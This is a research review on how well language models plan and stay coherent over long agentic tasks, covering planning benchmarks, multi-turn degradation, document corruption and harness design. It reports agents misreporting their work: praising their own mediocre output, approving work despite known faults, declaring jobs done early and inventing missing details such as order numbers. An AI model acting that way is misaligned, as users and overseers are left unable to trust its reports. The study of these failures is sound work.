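By September 2024, the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of PlanBench's 600 standard problems, which have three to five blocks and need 2 to 16 steps. No ordinary model reached 5% on the disguised version. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, then tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It solved 97.8% of the standard problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, or 37.3% when the new names were random strings.

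On 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and plans of at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved only 23.6%. The pⁿ formula cannot explain a fall this steep. Even if every small problem had needed two steps and every large one forty, the formula would predict 0.978²⁰, or about 64%. So the larger problems probably had plans that were harder to find as well as longer. Valmeekam and colleagues also suspected that OpenAI had limited how long the model could reason, which would have lowered its score.

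The model had particular trouble identifying impossible goals. Given 100 problems with no solution, it correctly labelled 27 as unsolvable and produced a full plan for 54. Kambhampati's group had described earlier models as approximate retrievers of plans. They accepted that o1 was something new, an approximate reasoner, but objected that it offered no guarantees and cost too much. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 standard problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds per problem and cost $42 per hundred.

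### Language models against classical planners

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp set a much harder test, which they later extended to newer models. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The domains include Blocksworld, elevator scheduling, parcel delivery, planetary rovers and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some need more than a thousand steps.

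Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it couldn't write a program to do the search. VAL checked every plan. The classical planners, including two winners from the 2023 competition, had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task.

| System | Standard tasks solved (of 360) | Disguised tasks solved (of 360) |
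|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any planner, and GPT-5 matched LAMA, the planner that earlier studies of language models most often used for comparison. These results refute the general claim that language models can't plan on their own, at least for problems of this type. Newer models have come out since, so these scores are probably a lower bound on what current models can do.

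The lead of 11 tasks depends on the choice of domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the planner, Scorpion Maidu, in four domains and lost in the other four. It solved 44 tasks to the planner's 23 in Childsnack, which is about making sandwiches for children with allergies, but only 16 to the planner's 31 in the rovers domain. Without Childsnack, the planner would have led 211 to 201. The models did best where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions many times.

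The results on the disguised tasks are the best evidence against recall. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks when random strings replaced every name, whereas GPT-5 solved 53 fewer and DeepSeek-R1 solved 64 fewer. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised the puzzle anyway, for example by identifying Sokoban from boxes on a grid that move only when pushed. It consistently recognised four of the eight domains and never recognised the other four. If recognition explained its score, it should have lost far more tasks in the unrecognised domains, but it lost seven in each group. It used many more reasoning tokens on the disguised tasks, sometimes reaching the limit of 65,536.

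Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one for the elevator with 1,729. A model with an uncorrected error rate of 1% per step would almost never write a valid plan that long, though an elevator plan is mostly repeated pick-ups and drop-offs.

Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on 115 of the 360 tasks. A company with a validator might find this acceptable, because it could reject each bad plan and ask for another. Without a validator, it would act on a wrong plan nearly a third of the time. The planners also need far less computing power. They run on a single processor core and typically finish within seconds when they succeed, while the models need clusters of specialised chips.

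### Making a plan and answering questions about one

Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *ACPBench Hard*. They asked 15 models 1,040 open-ended questions of the kind a planner answers while searching, and most scores were below 65%. The best model, o1-preview, correctly listed all the possible actions in a state only 44% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 25% of the time.

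In the three-block puzzle, the answer to that question is "unstack C from A" and "pick up B". Other questions ask for a fact that can never become true, or for a landmark, which is a fact that must become true at some point in every successful plan. "A is clear" is a landmark in the puzzle because the hand can't pick up A until C is off it.

These findings are compatible with Gemini 3.1 Pro's success. The models tested are older, and Kokel and colleagues capped most answers at 1,000 tokens, and those from OpenAI's open models at 4,000, which probably hurt the reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than the non-reasoning model DeepSeek V3 on six of the eight types of question. The scoring was also strict, since a list with one action missing earned nothing. With partial credit, o1-preview would have scored 57% instead of 44%.

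The questions also test skills that planning often doesn't require. A planner needs only one route to the goal, and a model can find a good one without listing all the alternatives. GPT-OSS 120B never produced a complete list of possible actions, yet it chose a next action that led closer to the goal 78% of the time. Showing that an action can never become possible is harder still, because it requires an argument about every state the agent could reach. The best score on naming such an action was 13%.

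Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested whether these are in fact separate abilities. They gave the same questions to eleven open models with up to 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. They then applied item response theory, which examiners use to estimate pupils' abilities and the difficulty of questions from a table of right and wrong answers. The best balance of fit and simplicity came from a formula with two abilities,

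P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities, and b₁ and b₂ are how much of each the question requires. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the terms are 95% and 20%, the chance of a correct answer is 19%, and perfecting the first ability raises that chance only to 20%.

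Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning, which covers whether an action is possible and what it changes. It improved markedly with larger models and with written reasoning. The second, structural enumeration, covers what the agent can and can't eventually reach and what every route must pass through. It barely improved. The models could often recognise answers that they couldn't produce. When asked for an action that can never become possible, models using written reasoning were right 69% of the time when they chose from a list, but about 3% of the time when they had to name one themselves.

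An experiment supports this interpretation. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on questions about reachable facts rose from 57% to 70% when it received a complete and correct list of the reachable states. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference in a separate comparison, and a false list lowered accuracy by 23 points.

This distinction matters for unattended agents. Answering "What happens if I pay this refund now?" takes operational reasoning, while answering "Could any sequence of events make us pay it twice?" takes enumeration, and a cautious shop owner would ask the second question. But Huang and colleagues tested no frontier models, and a trend that is flat up to 27 billion parameters may not stay flat for much larger models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's high scores don't settle this, because Corrêa and colleagues never asked it to show that something was impossible.

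### Trips, shopping carts and missing tools

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary requests rather than PDDL, which most users don't write, and still checks the results with code. A request might be for a trip of several days for three people within a budget. The agent has to look up trains, hotels, opening hours and prices, then write a schedule that accounts for every minute. In the shopping tasks, it has to fill a cart at the lowest total cost. Some coupons apply only above a certain amount, so choosing a more expensive item sometimes lowers the total. The database always has exactly one best solution.

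In January 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, got 44.6% of the tasks completely right (35.0% for travel and 54.2% for shopping). With reasoning turned off, the same model scored 4.5%. Careful planning also required many lookups, with GPT-5.2 making about 224 tool calls per trip.

GPT-5.2's travel plans did much better on partial credit. They averaged 88.5% for feasibility, which the code judges along eight dimensions, and 83.3% met all the traveller's personal requirements. Zhang and colleagues take the gap between these scores and the 35% of plans that were perfect as a sign that agents fail to combine correct parts into a coherent whole. But most of the gap may arise simply because a perfect plan has to pass every check. If the agent passed each of the eight feasibility checks 88.5% of the time and the personal requirements 83.3% of the time, independently, about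 31% of its plans would be perfect.

The errors are better support for Zhang and colleagues' claim. They examined 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5 and found that the most common error was failing to make the whole plan fit together, for example by scheduling overlapping activities or combining coupons poorly. The agent also often missed limits that the user hadn't mentioned, as when it booked a flight with two seats left for four people. A traveller would quickly notice some of these errors but might miss others, such as a museum visit planned for a Monday, when the museum is closed.

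An agent in a large company may also have to find out which tools exist. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools, none of which the agent can see at the start. The agent searches for tools by describing the information it has or needs, and every task takes at least five different tool calls. In June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77% of the tasks correctly, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 63% and GPT-5.4 52%. Successful models tended to search backwards from the goal as well as forwards from the information they had.

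Liu and colleagues then broke some of the tools, always leaving at least one route to the answer. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to about 30% when only one route remained, and to 11% when that route was the longest one. Tools that returned false values without an error message, such as "tuna" for the status of a refund, did the most damage. When GPT-5.4 called one of these tools, it used the false value in a later call 56% of the time. None of the four models analysed in detail did so after an explicit error message.

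In 72% of GPT-5.4's failures in tests without broken tools, the agent made some progress, then left every route to the answer and never made progress again. Across the four models, the agent had already found a tool that would have helped before 78% of the calls that made no progress. In the tests with broken tools, letting agents continue after a wrong answer improved most models' scores by less than five points.

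GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B usually failed in different ways, which matters to whoever deploys them. GPT-5.4 gave up in 77% of its failures, although the instructions stated that every task had a solution. Llama gave a wrong value in 82% of its failures. The shop could pass GPT-5.4's unfinished cases to a clerk, but it might not discover Llama's mistakes until a customer complained. These detailed results don't include Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model.

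### Plans inside the network

A model might also plan without writing anything down. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line about hunger that ended "like a starving rabbit". Features are patterns of activity in the network that correspond to concepts, and those for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote the first word of its line. This suggests that it considered rhymes in advance, rather than looking for one only at the end.

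The researchers suppressed features to test whether the model uses them, since a feature can be active without being used. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "a powerful habit", according to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025). When they suppressed the feature for words that rhyme with "it", the line ended in "jaguar", according to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*. The planned ending therefore shaped the words before it. A model that writes one token at a time can still look ahead, contrary to what critics of such models often assume.

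Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, distinguish forward planning from backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation shapes the words before it. They found both in Qwen-3 models over very short distances. Asked to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" because it was about to write "accountant", while smaller versions often wrote "a". In couplets, even the larger models showed no backward planning, although they rhymed more than half the time.

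Other work from 2026 gives mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models, some with only a billion parameters. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from the internal state of many models at the end of the first line. But altering that state affected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models kept referring back to the word they had to rhyme with. Finding information about a future word inside a model therefore doesn't show that the model uses it to plan.

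For longer reasoning, *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that internal states generally hold little information about later steps, except in tasks with a regular structure. So the hidden planning researchers have found reaches about as far as the end of a line of verse. An agent's plan for a refund or a week in Nanjing is most likely in the text it writes as it reasons, which would help explain why GPT-5.2 did so badly on trips and shopping without reasoning. If so, the harness has to keep that text, or a good summary of it, for as long as the agent needs the plan.

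### When the world doesn't match the file

Standard PDDL problems assume that the planner knows the state, that each action has one certain outcome, and that only the plan's actions change the world. The second assumption failed in the kettle refund, when the payment tool timed out. In the domain file, paying makes "refund paid" true, so a plan that pays once and closes the ticket is valid. But the agent also needs to know what to do if no confirmation arrives, and a fixed list of actions can't include steps that depend on what happens.

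*PlanBench* includes a simple test of whether a model can adapt to change. The tester moves a block to an unexpected place partway through a plan, tells the model, and asks for a new plan. A deployed agent usually has to notice the change itself, and the silent failures in *PlanBench-XL* suggest that noticing is often the harder part.

A validator also checks plans only against the rules in its domain file, so if the programmer forgets the rule about photographs, it will approve refunds without them. For a job with a written policy, the shop can write the file once, test it and check every plan against it, which makes it considerably safer to leave the agent unattended on bounded tasks. The shop could also have a classical planner write the plans and use the language model only to translate each customer's request into PDDL, as Valmeekam and colleagues recommend.

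A request such as "Cut our refund costs without annoying good customers" comes with no such file, and a model can mistranslate a task even when the rules are complete. Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B all the rules of a puzzle and asked it to write a program to list every state an agent could reach. Whenever the program produced the right list, the final answer was also right. But on 68 of the 130 questions about reachable facts, the model described the puzzle incorrectly or made a mistake in the search.

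## Controlled experiments on staying coherent across steps

An agent with a correct plan can still lose its place while carrying it out. Controlled experiments test for this by changing one thing, such as the number of steps or the amount of earlier text, while keeping the rest of the task the same. They are the most direct tests of the chaining premise, which is that a model's abilities hold up when each step builds on the last.

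### Following a plan for many steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested execution without planning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave each model a dictionary of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt contained all the necessary knowledge and the words served as the plan, so only the number of turns changed.

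The first experiments tested open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters that answered without written reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, a model's chance of a run without mistakes would not fall below 50% until turn 69.

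Accuracy on each turn fell as the run went on, either because the text was getting longer or because it contained the model's own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the history at a chosen rate and measured accuracy at the hundredth turn. Very large models such as Kimi K2 were almost perfect when the history was free of errors, so length alone had little effect on their accuracy. But their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and found that making models larger did not reduce it.

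*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* found that wrong steps tend to follow wrong steps, but a hard stretch of work could also cause this pattern. In the dictionary experiment, the researchers chose where to put the errors, so the errors must have caused the extra mistakes.

Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on didn't show this effect. Their accuracy at the hundredth turn was the same whether all their earlier answers were right or all were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may train a model to get the task right instead of continuing the pattern of the earlier text. They also suggest that the model works through each turn independently because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns. Removing earlier turns also helped models without reasoning, while telling them to check their answers only partly worked. But a refund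 agent can't always discard earlier turns, because without a record of its first payment it may pay again.

Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single reply. Given one long list of words, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Large models that answered without reasoning managed six at most. The study dates from September 2025, so current models may well manage more steps.

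The task is much simpler than an agent's work, since every step is the same and an agent with a calculator wouldn't do the sums itself. But Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including a simulated online shop.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

Three months earlier, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple had reached a more pessimistic conclusion about reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, among others, on four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces: the Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, a river crossing and a block-stacking puzzle. Each model had 25 attempts at each size.

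Models without reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but neither kind solved any of the largest. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed completely, these models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Giving them an explicit algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

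Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that some of the river crossings were impossible. With six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the models scored zero for not solving it. This objection invalidates the results for those cases but doesn't affect the other three puzzles.

Lawsen's objection about output limits is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough to solve a Tower of Hanoi with twelve disks. Most models collapsed before nine disks, which take only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and argues that models stop early without needing to. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". An agent that abandons a batch of refunds halfway still hasn't done the job, but stopping early is a different failure from not knowing how to continue, and probably easier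 to fix.

To show that the models knew the method, Lawsen asked several of them to write a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 32,767 moves. Their programs were nearly always correct, though he ran too few trials to give precise figures. Sinha and colleagues also attribute the collapse to execution, because the models followed the correct plan for many moves before making a mistake. This explanation fits the Tower of Hanoi, where a simple rule gives every move, but it fits block-stacking less well, because the models had to search for the shortest solution.

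Later models have stayed coherent well past the point where the models Apple tested collapsed. GPT-5 produced a valid elevator plan of 1,729 steps. The task was not one of Apple's puzzles, but the result makes a general limit of a few hundred moves very hard to believe.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Unlike puzzles, customers often don't state everything at the start. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took tasks with complete instructions and had a simulated user reveal the instructions a piece at a time. In one task, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants to know how long it will take to have 60. The answer is five hours. A model that replies before the user mentions the melting will say three, and then has to abandon that answer.

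"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models in more than 200,000 conversations on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. Scores fell by 39% on average when the instructions came in pieces over several messages instead of all at once. When the same pieces came as a list in one message, models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. They also wrote longer answers, which tended to contain more assumptions.

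Each model attempted every task ten times, which let Laban and colleagues separate ability from reliability. A model's score in its best runs fell by only 16%, but it became much less reliable, as the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled to about 50 percentage points. The models tended to propose a full answer too early and then rely on it.

GPT-4o scored 91% on four of the tasks when it received the list in one message, 77% when the same list came at the end of a conversation that had already revealed the pieces, and 59% after that conversation without the list. The list contained everything the model needed, so the 14-point drop from 91% to 77% comes from the earlier conversation, including the model's own premature answers.

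Other papers have since found the same drop. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports it in all five models tested, though the models that did best with complete instructions did not always hold up best in conversation. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) finds it in question answering too, with or without a search tool. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the drop occurs because models misread what the user wants, not because they lose ability. Consistent with this, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) recovered 92 to 100% of the original performance in *Found in Conversation* by training small open models to answer in conversation as they would answer a complete request.

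The best evidence on newer models comes from *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026). Its simulated user also changes details and switches tasks, for example from finding a restaurant to booking one. By the last of up to seven turns, the user's request exactly matches the original task, so the original checker can mark the result. The table compares accuracy on a complete request with accuracy on a changing one.

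| Model | School maths | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99% → 80.5% | 80% → 71% | 65% → 57% | 86% → 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% → 82% | 75% → 72% | 51% → 40% | 86% → 84% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5% → 78.5% | 76% → 53% | 36% → 15% | 76% → 76% |
| GPT 5.1 | 98% → 82% | 72% → 66% | 49% → 34% | 72% → 0% |

GPT 5.1's zero is weak evidence about coherence because the agent easily used up its allowance of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on looking around the code. DeepSeek V3.2 was allowed 200. The software test had only 50 tasks, so GPT 5.5's six-point drop on it amounts to three tasks.

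The maths result is harder to dismiss because it comes from 200 problems that the models otherwise solve almost perfectly. A coding agent can check the current state of its work in the files, while in the maths problems only the conversation shows which numbers are still current. That might explain why performance held up better on software repair, but Tack and colleagues did not test this.

Repeated change requests can also break code that worked. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six older models, including GPT-4o, over eight turns of requested changes. Depending on the model, 40 to 73% of programs lost some behaviour that had been correct, and later turns rarely restored it. A company would catch many of these losses by rerunning its old tests after every change.

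### Working with a longer history

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) measures the effect of length on agents that use tools by keeping the request fixed and enlarging the environment. In one task, a student wants all her final exams listed in a spreadsheet, and the details are scattered over course pages and emails. The researchers can enlarge this environment by adding courses, announcements and irrelevant messages. They measure its size in tokens, counting what an agent would have to read to see everything relevant. The benchmark has 15 tasks at seven sizes, with five versions of each, and a program checks the final result.

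| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72% | 60% | 39% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64% | 40% | 21% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% | 61% | 11% | 7% |

Some of the collapse at the largest size happened because the text no longer fitted in the context window. Claude Opus 4.5 can take in 200,000 tokens and DeepSeek-V3.2 130,000, and the harness dropped the oldest text beyond that. But GPT-5.2 can take in 400,000 and still fell to 21%. Zeng and colleagues found that agents with a long history forgot earlier instructions and altered details as they copied them. Beyond 96,000 tokens, the number of tool calls also levelled off, although there was more to read.

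More courses also mean more exams to find, and a single mistake fails the task. If every 8,000 tokens added the same independent risk of a mistake, Claude's score would fall from 96% at 8,000 tokens to 52% at 128,000. It actually scored 34%, so the extra work may explain much of the drop but probably not all of it. The same calculation gives less than 1% for GPT-5.2, which actually scored 39%, so its failures were probably concentrated in tasks that were hard for it at any length.

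Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, tested how adding unrelated history affects agents' success on the same web tasks. They split each task in two, so that the second half relied on the first, as when a user saves a film to a watchlist and later says "Buy that movie we saved earlier". They inserted records of irrelevant web tasks between the halves, up to a total of 150,000 tokens. Success fell from 40–50% without the insertions to below 10% in the worst cases. At 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 3% of runs and o4-mini, a reasoning model, in 21%.

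In many failures, the agent continued with the wrong task. For example, when asked for the map of a Six Flags park in Mexico, it might keep looking for restaurants on Yelp because that was the last task in its history. GPT-4.1 failed to get back to the right website in 72% of runs. However, the researchers also moved the agent to the last irrelevant website before it began the second half, so the drop combines the effects of a longer history and a misleading starting point. The types of error showed no clear trend with the length of the history.

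All four models in that test date from 2025 or earlier. Queen and Zou found that newer models have largely stopped missing facts in the middle of a long text. But finding a fact on request is easier than remembering to use it unprompted. LOCA-bench tested newer models and found that agents still had trouble with the harder skill.

### Rewriting the same document

Errors can also accumulate in the files an agent edits, where they remain after the conversation ends. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this with pairs of edits in which the second should restore the original document. For example, a model might split a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order. The researchers chained ten pairs and began a new session for each edit, so the model received only the current files.

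After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 81% of the documents' content on average, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 73% and GPT 5.4 kept 72%. Across all 19 models, about half of the content was lost. Python code was an exception, and 17 of the models preserved it almost perfectly. Gemini preserved documents that well in only 11 of the 52 fields tested, which ranged from recipes to crystallography.

About 80% of the damage came from pairs of edits that each lowered the score by at least ten points, rather than from gradual wear. At least one such pair occurred in 38% of Gemini's runs and 55% of GPT 5.4's. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the strongest mostly altered it, which a reader is less likely to notice. For example, a reader who would spot that a recipe is missing its butter may not notice that it lists 800 grams instead of 200.

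A short trial can miss a decline that appears over more steps. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored 91% after two edits, but after twenty, GPT-5 scored 48% and Kimi K2.5 scored 64%. Basic tools for editing files and running code didn't help the four models that received them. GPT 5.4 ended at 68% with tools and 72% without.

The test is harsher than most office work, because the model can never consult the original and there is no backup. Models are also improving quickly. GPT-4o scored 15%, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 72%. The newest models tested are from March 2026, so current ones may do considerably better.

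Compaction carries a similar risk because the model replaces the record of its work with a summary that later steps depend on. If the summary leaves out a detail, the agent has to find it again or do without it. In LOCA-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 made more tool calls than the other models, largely to recover text that the harness had cut. Summaries are safer when the original stays available. Chung and colleagues kept the history and had the web agents summarize the relevant parts before each step, and three of the four models did better at 150,000 tokens.

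### Choosing tools and knowing when to stop

Picking a tool is a classification task, and models do it well when the request is clear. Albayaydh and colleagues report that leading models are good at picking a function from a single message, but considerably worse when they must track several turns or decide whether to use a tool at all. When a request lacks a necessary detail, models tend to invent a plausible value instead of asking for it. For example, a refund agent that made up an order number could refund the wrong customer.

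In Laban and colleagues' experiment with divided instructions, which included the 2025 models Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, Gemini wrote the correct tool calls for 98% of requests given all at once but only 36% of the same requests given in pieces. GPT-4.1 fell from 95% to 63%. A company that tests its agent only on complete requests could badly overestimate how well it will handle customers.

An agent also has to judge whether it has finished. Chung and colleagues found that agents wrongly ended the task in 3% of runs with o4-mini and 16% with Claude 3.7. One agent, asked for cruises from Miami to the Bahamas, ran a general search for cruises and stopped. Agents more often failed to stop. In 44% of its runs, GPT-4.1 ran out of steps while repeating the same useless actions.

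### Where long runs break down

Two large studies examined failed runs to find out what went wrong. One of them, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), collected more than 3,100 runs on HORIZON, a set of tasks that can be lengthened in four settings: websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. It plots success against task length for GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, neither a flagship model. Both did fairly well at first, then failed abruptly as the tasks got longer. On websites, this happened after very little lengthening.

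They lengthened the operating system and database tasks by inserting steps that the agent could not skip, such as permission checks, and the website and robot tasks by joining separate tasks together. An agent that completes 60% of single tasks would complete four separate ones in a row only 13% of the time, even if it never lost track of anything. The steep fall on websites is therefore weak evidence of incoherence.

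Wang and colleagues used a language model to sort the failures into seven categories. They distinguish an agent that ignores a rule still in its context from one that has lost the rule because the text no longer fits in the context window. A larger window can fix only the second problem. They conclude that planning and memory failures dominate long tasks and that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve them. But memory limits, ignored rules and false assumptions together made up only 27.5% of the failures. People also checked the labels on just 40 runs, and the study did not test the strongest models.

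Failures are easier to diagnose in coding agents, because researchers can compare each run with the fix that programmers adopted. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 16,758 runs with seven models, of which GPT-5 was the newest. On a Python benchmark, under two of the three harnesses, the stronger models found and edited the right functions in 60 to 69% of their failed runs but still produced a wrong fix. On a benchmark with several programming languages, the figure was 21 to 33% under one of those harnesses, because agents more often failed to find the right code.

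Kim and colleagues examined 914 of the Python failures in which the agent had edited the right place. They classed 40% as coherence collapse, meaning the agent reached the right code and then abandoned or broke its own progress. These runs make up 23% of all failures under that harness. In most of them, the agent edited the right file at least three times and none of the edits survived. Some of these runs may be ordinary debugging that didn't work out.

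The clearest cases are 97 runs in which the agent wrote something close to the correct fix and later overwrote it. In five of them, the discarded version was identical to the programmers' fix, and all five passed the tests when the researchers resubmitted them. These five runs are a tiny share of about 1,600 failures, but in each the agent had finished the job and kept editing. Unsuccessful repeated edits were much more common in longer runs, but agents overwrote nearly correct fixes about as often in short runs as in long ones. Shortening the history would therefore probably not prevent the overwriting, though a harness that saved any version that passed its tests might.

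## Experiments that keep the model and change the software around it

The claim is usually about models, but companies deploy a model inside a harness, the software around it. If an agent works coherently for six hours, the coherence may come from the model or from a harness that kept restating the task. Chen and colleagues call separating the two contributions one of the field's most important open measurement problems. Researchers study it by running the same model on the same tasks in different harnesses.

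Changing the harness can substantially change a model's score and reverse the ranking of two models. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on 63 hard command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench 4 benchmark. In the OpenHands harness, Claude completed 36 tasks and GPT completed 31. In PI, a sparser harness, Claude completed 19 and GPT completed 38.

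In these four results, the effect of the harness depends on the model. Switching from PI to OpenHands raised Claude's score by 27 percentage points and lowered GPT's by 11. On average, GPT scored 11 points higher than Claude, and OpenHands scored 8 points higher than PI. An analysis of variance attributes about 66% of the variation to the particular pairing of model and harness, 22% to the model and 11% to the harness. These four results are the most extreme contrast in the study, so the pairing usually matters less.

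Other comparisons found smaller effects. *MedicalHarness* (2026) ran five models on 107 medical tasks. The model accounted for the largest share of the variation in outcomes, and the harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on long AI research tasks, and the models ranked in the same order in all three harness settings. The harness barely affected the best result of three runs, but affected the average result somewhat more.

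*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that the harness often matters more than the model when the models are of similar ability. This is compatible with the medical results, because the share attributed to each depends on which models and harnesses the researchers compare. If they choose five nearly equal models, the model's share will be small, and if they include one terrible harness, the harness's share will grow.

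### How a harness keeps a long run together

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, describes a design for coding projects too long for one context window. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a copy of its chat website, the agent tended to attempt everything at once and run out of context with a feature half built. Later in the project, an agent starting a new session would see that much of the site worked and declare the job done.

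Anthropic's remedy relied mostly on written records. In the first session, an "initializer" agent writes a start-up script, a progress file and a list of over 200 features, each with steps for testing it and all marked as failing. Every later session begins with an empty context, so the agent reads the progress file and the history of code changes. It then does a limited amount of work and leaves working code and an updated record. The list makes it harder for the agent to conclude that the site is finished while features are still failing.

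In a context reset, a new agent takes over from written notes, whereas in compaction the same agent continues from a summary. In a March 2026 post on harness design, Anthropic said it had used resets with Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model started wrapping up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, and compaction alone didn't stop this.

Retrieved memory keeps information outside the context window until the agent needs it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a permanent log of everything that happened in a session. The agent can reread any part of it, such as the events just before a particular action. If a summary leaves out a refund, the refund is still in the log, but the agent has to look for it.

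An agent can also pass part of the job to a sub-agent, which starts with a fresh context, does the work and returns a short report. A sub-agent might read 300 pages of supplier contracts and report the two clauses that matter, so the main agent doesn't have to read the rest. The risk is that the main agent leaves something important out of the instructions.

Finally, a separate agent can check the work. Anthropic found that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. Its March 2026 harness therefore had a planner, a builder and an evaluator that opened the finished application in a browser and clicked through it. The builder and evaluator agreed in advance on what would count as done, with 27 criteria for one stage. An engineer had to rewrite the evaluator's instructions several times, because at first it would find a real fault, decide the fault was minor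 and approve the work.

Anthropic tested this harness on a request to build a program for making simple video games. Without it, Claude Opus 4.5 produced a program whose games didn't respond to the player. The run with the harness produced a playable game, although a wall blocked the way, and cost more than 20 times as much. From one run of each kind, we can't tell how often the harness helps, or whether 20 of the cheaper runs would have included a good one.

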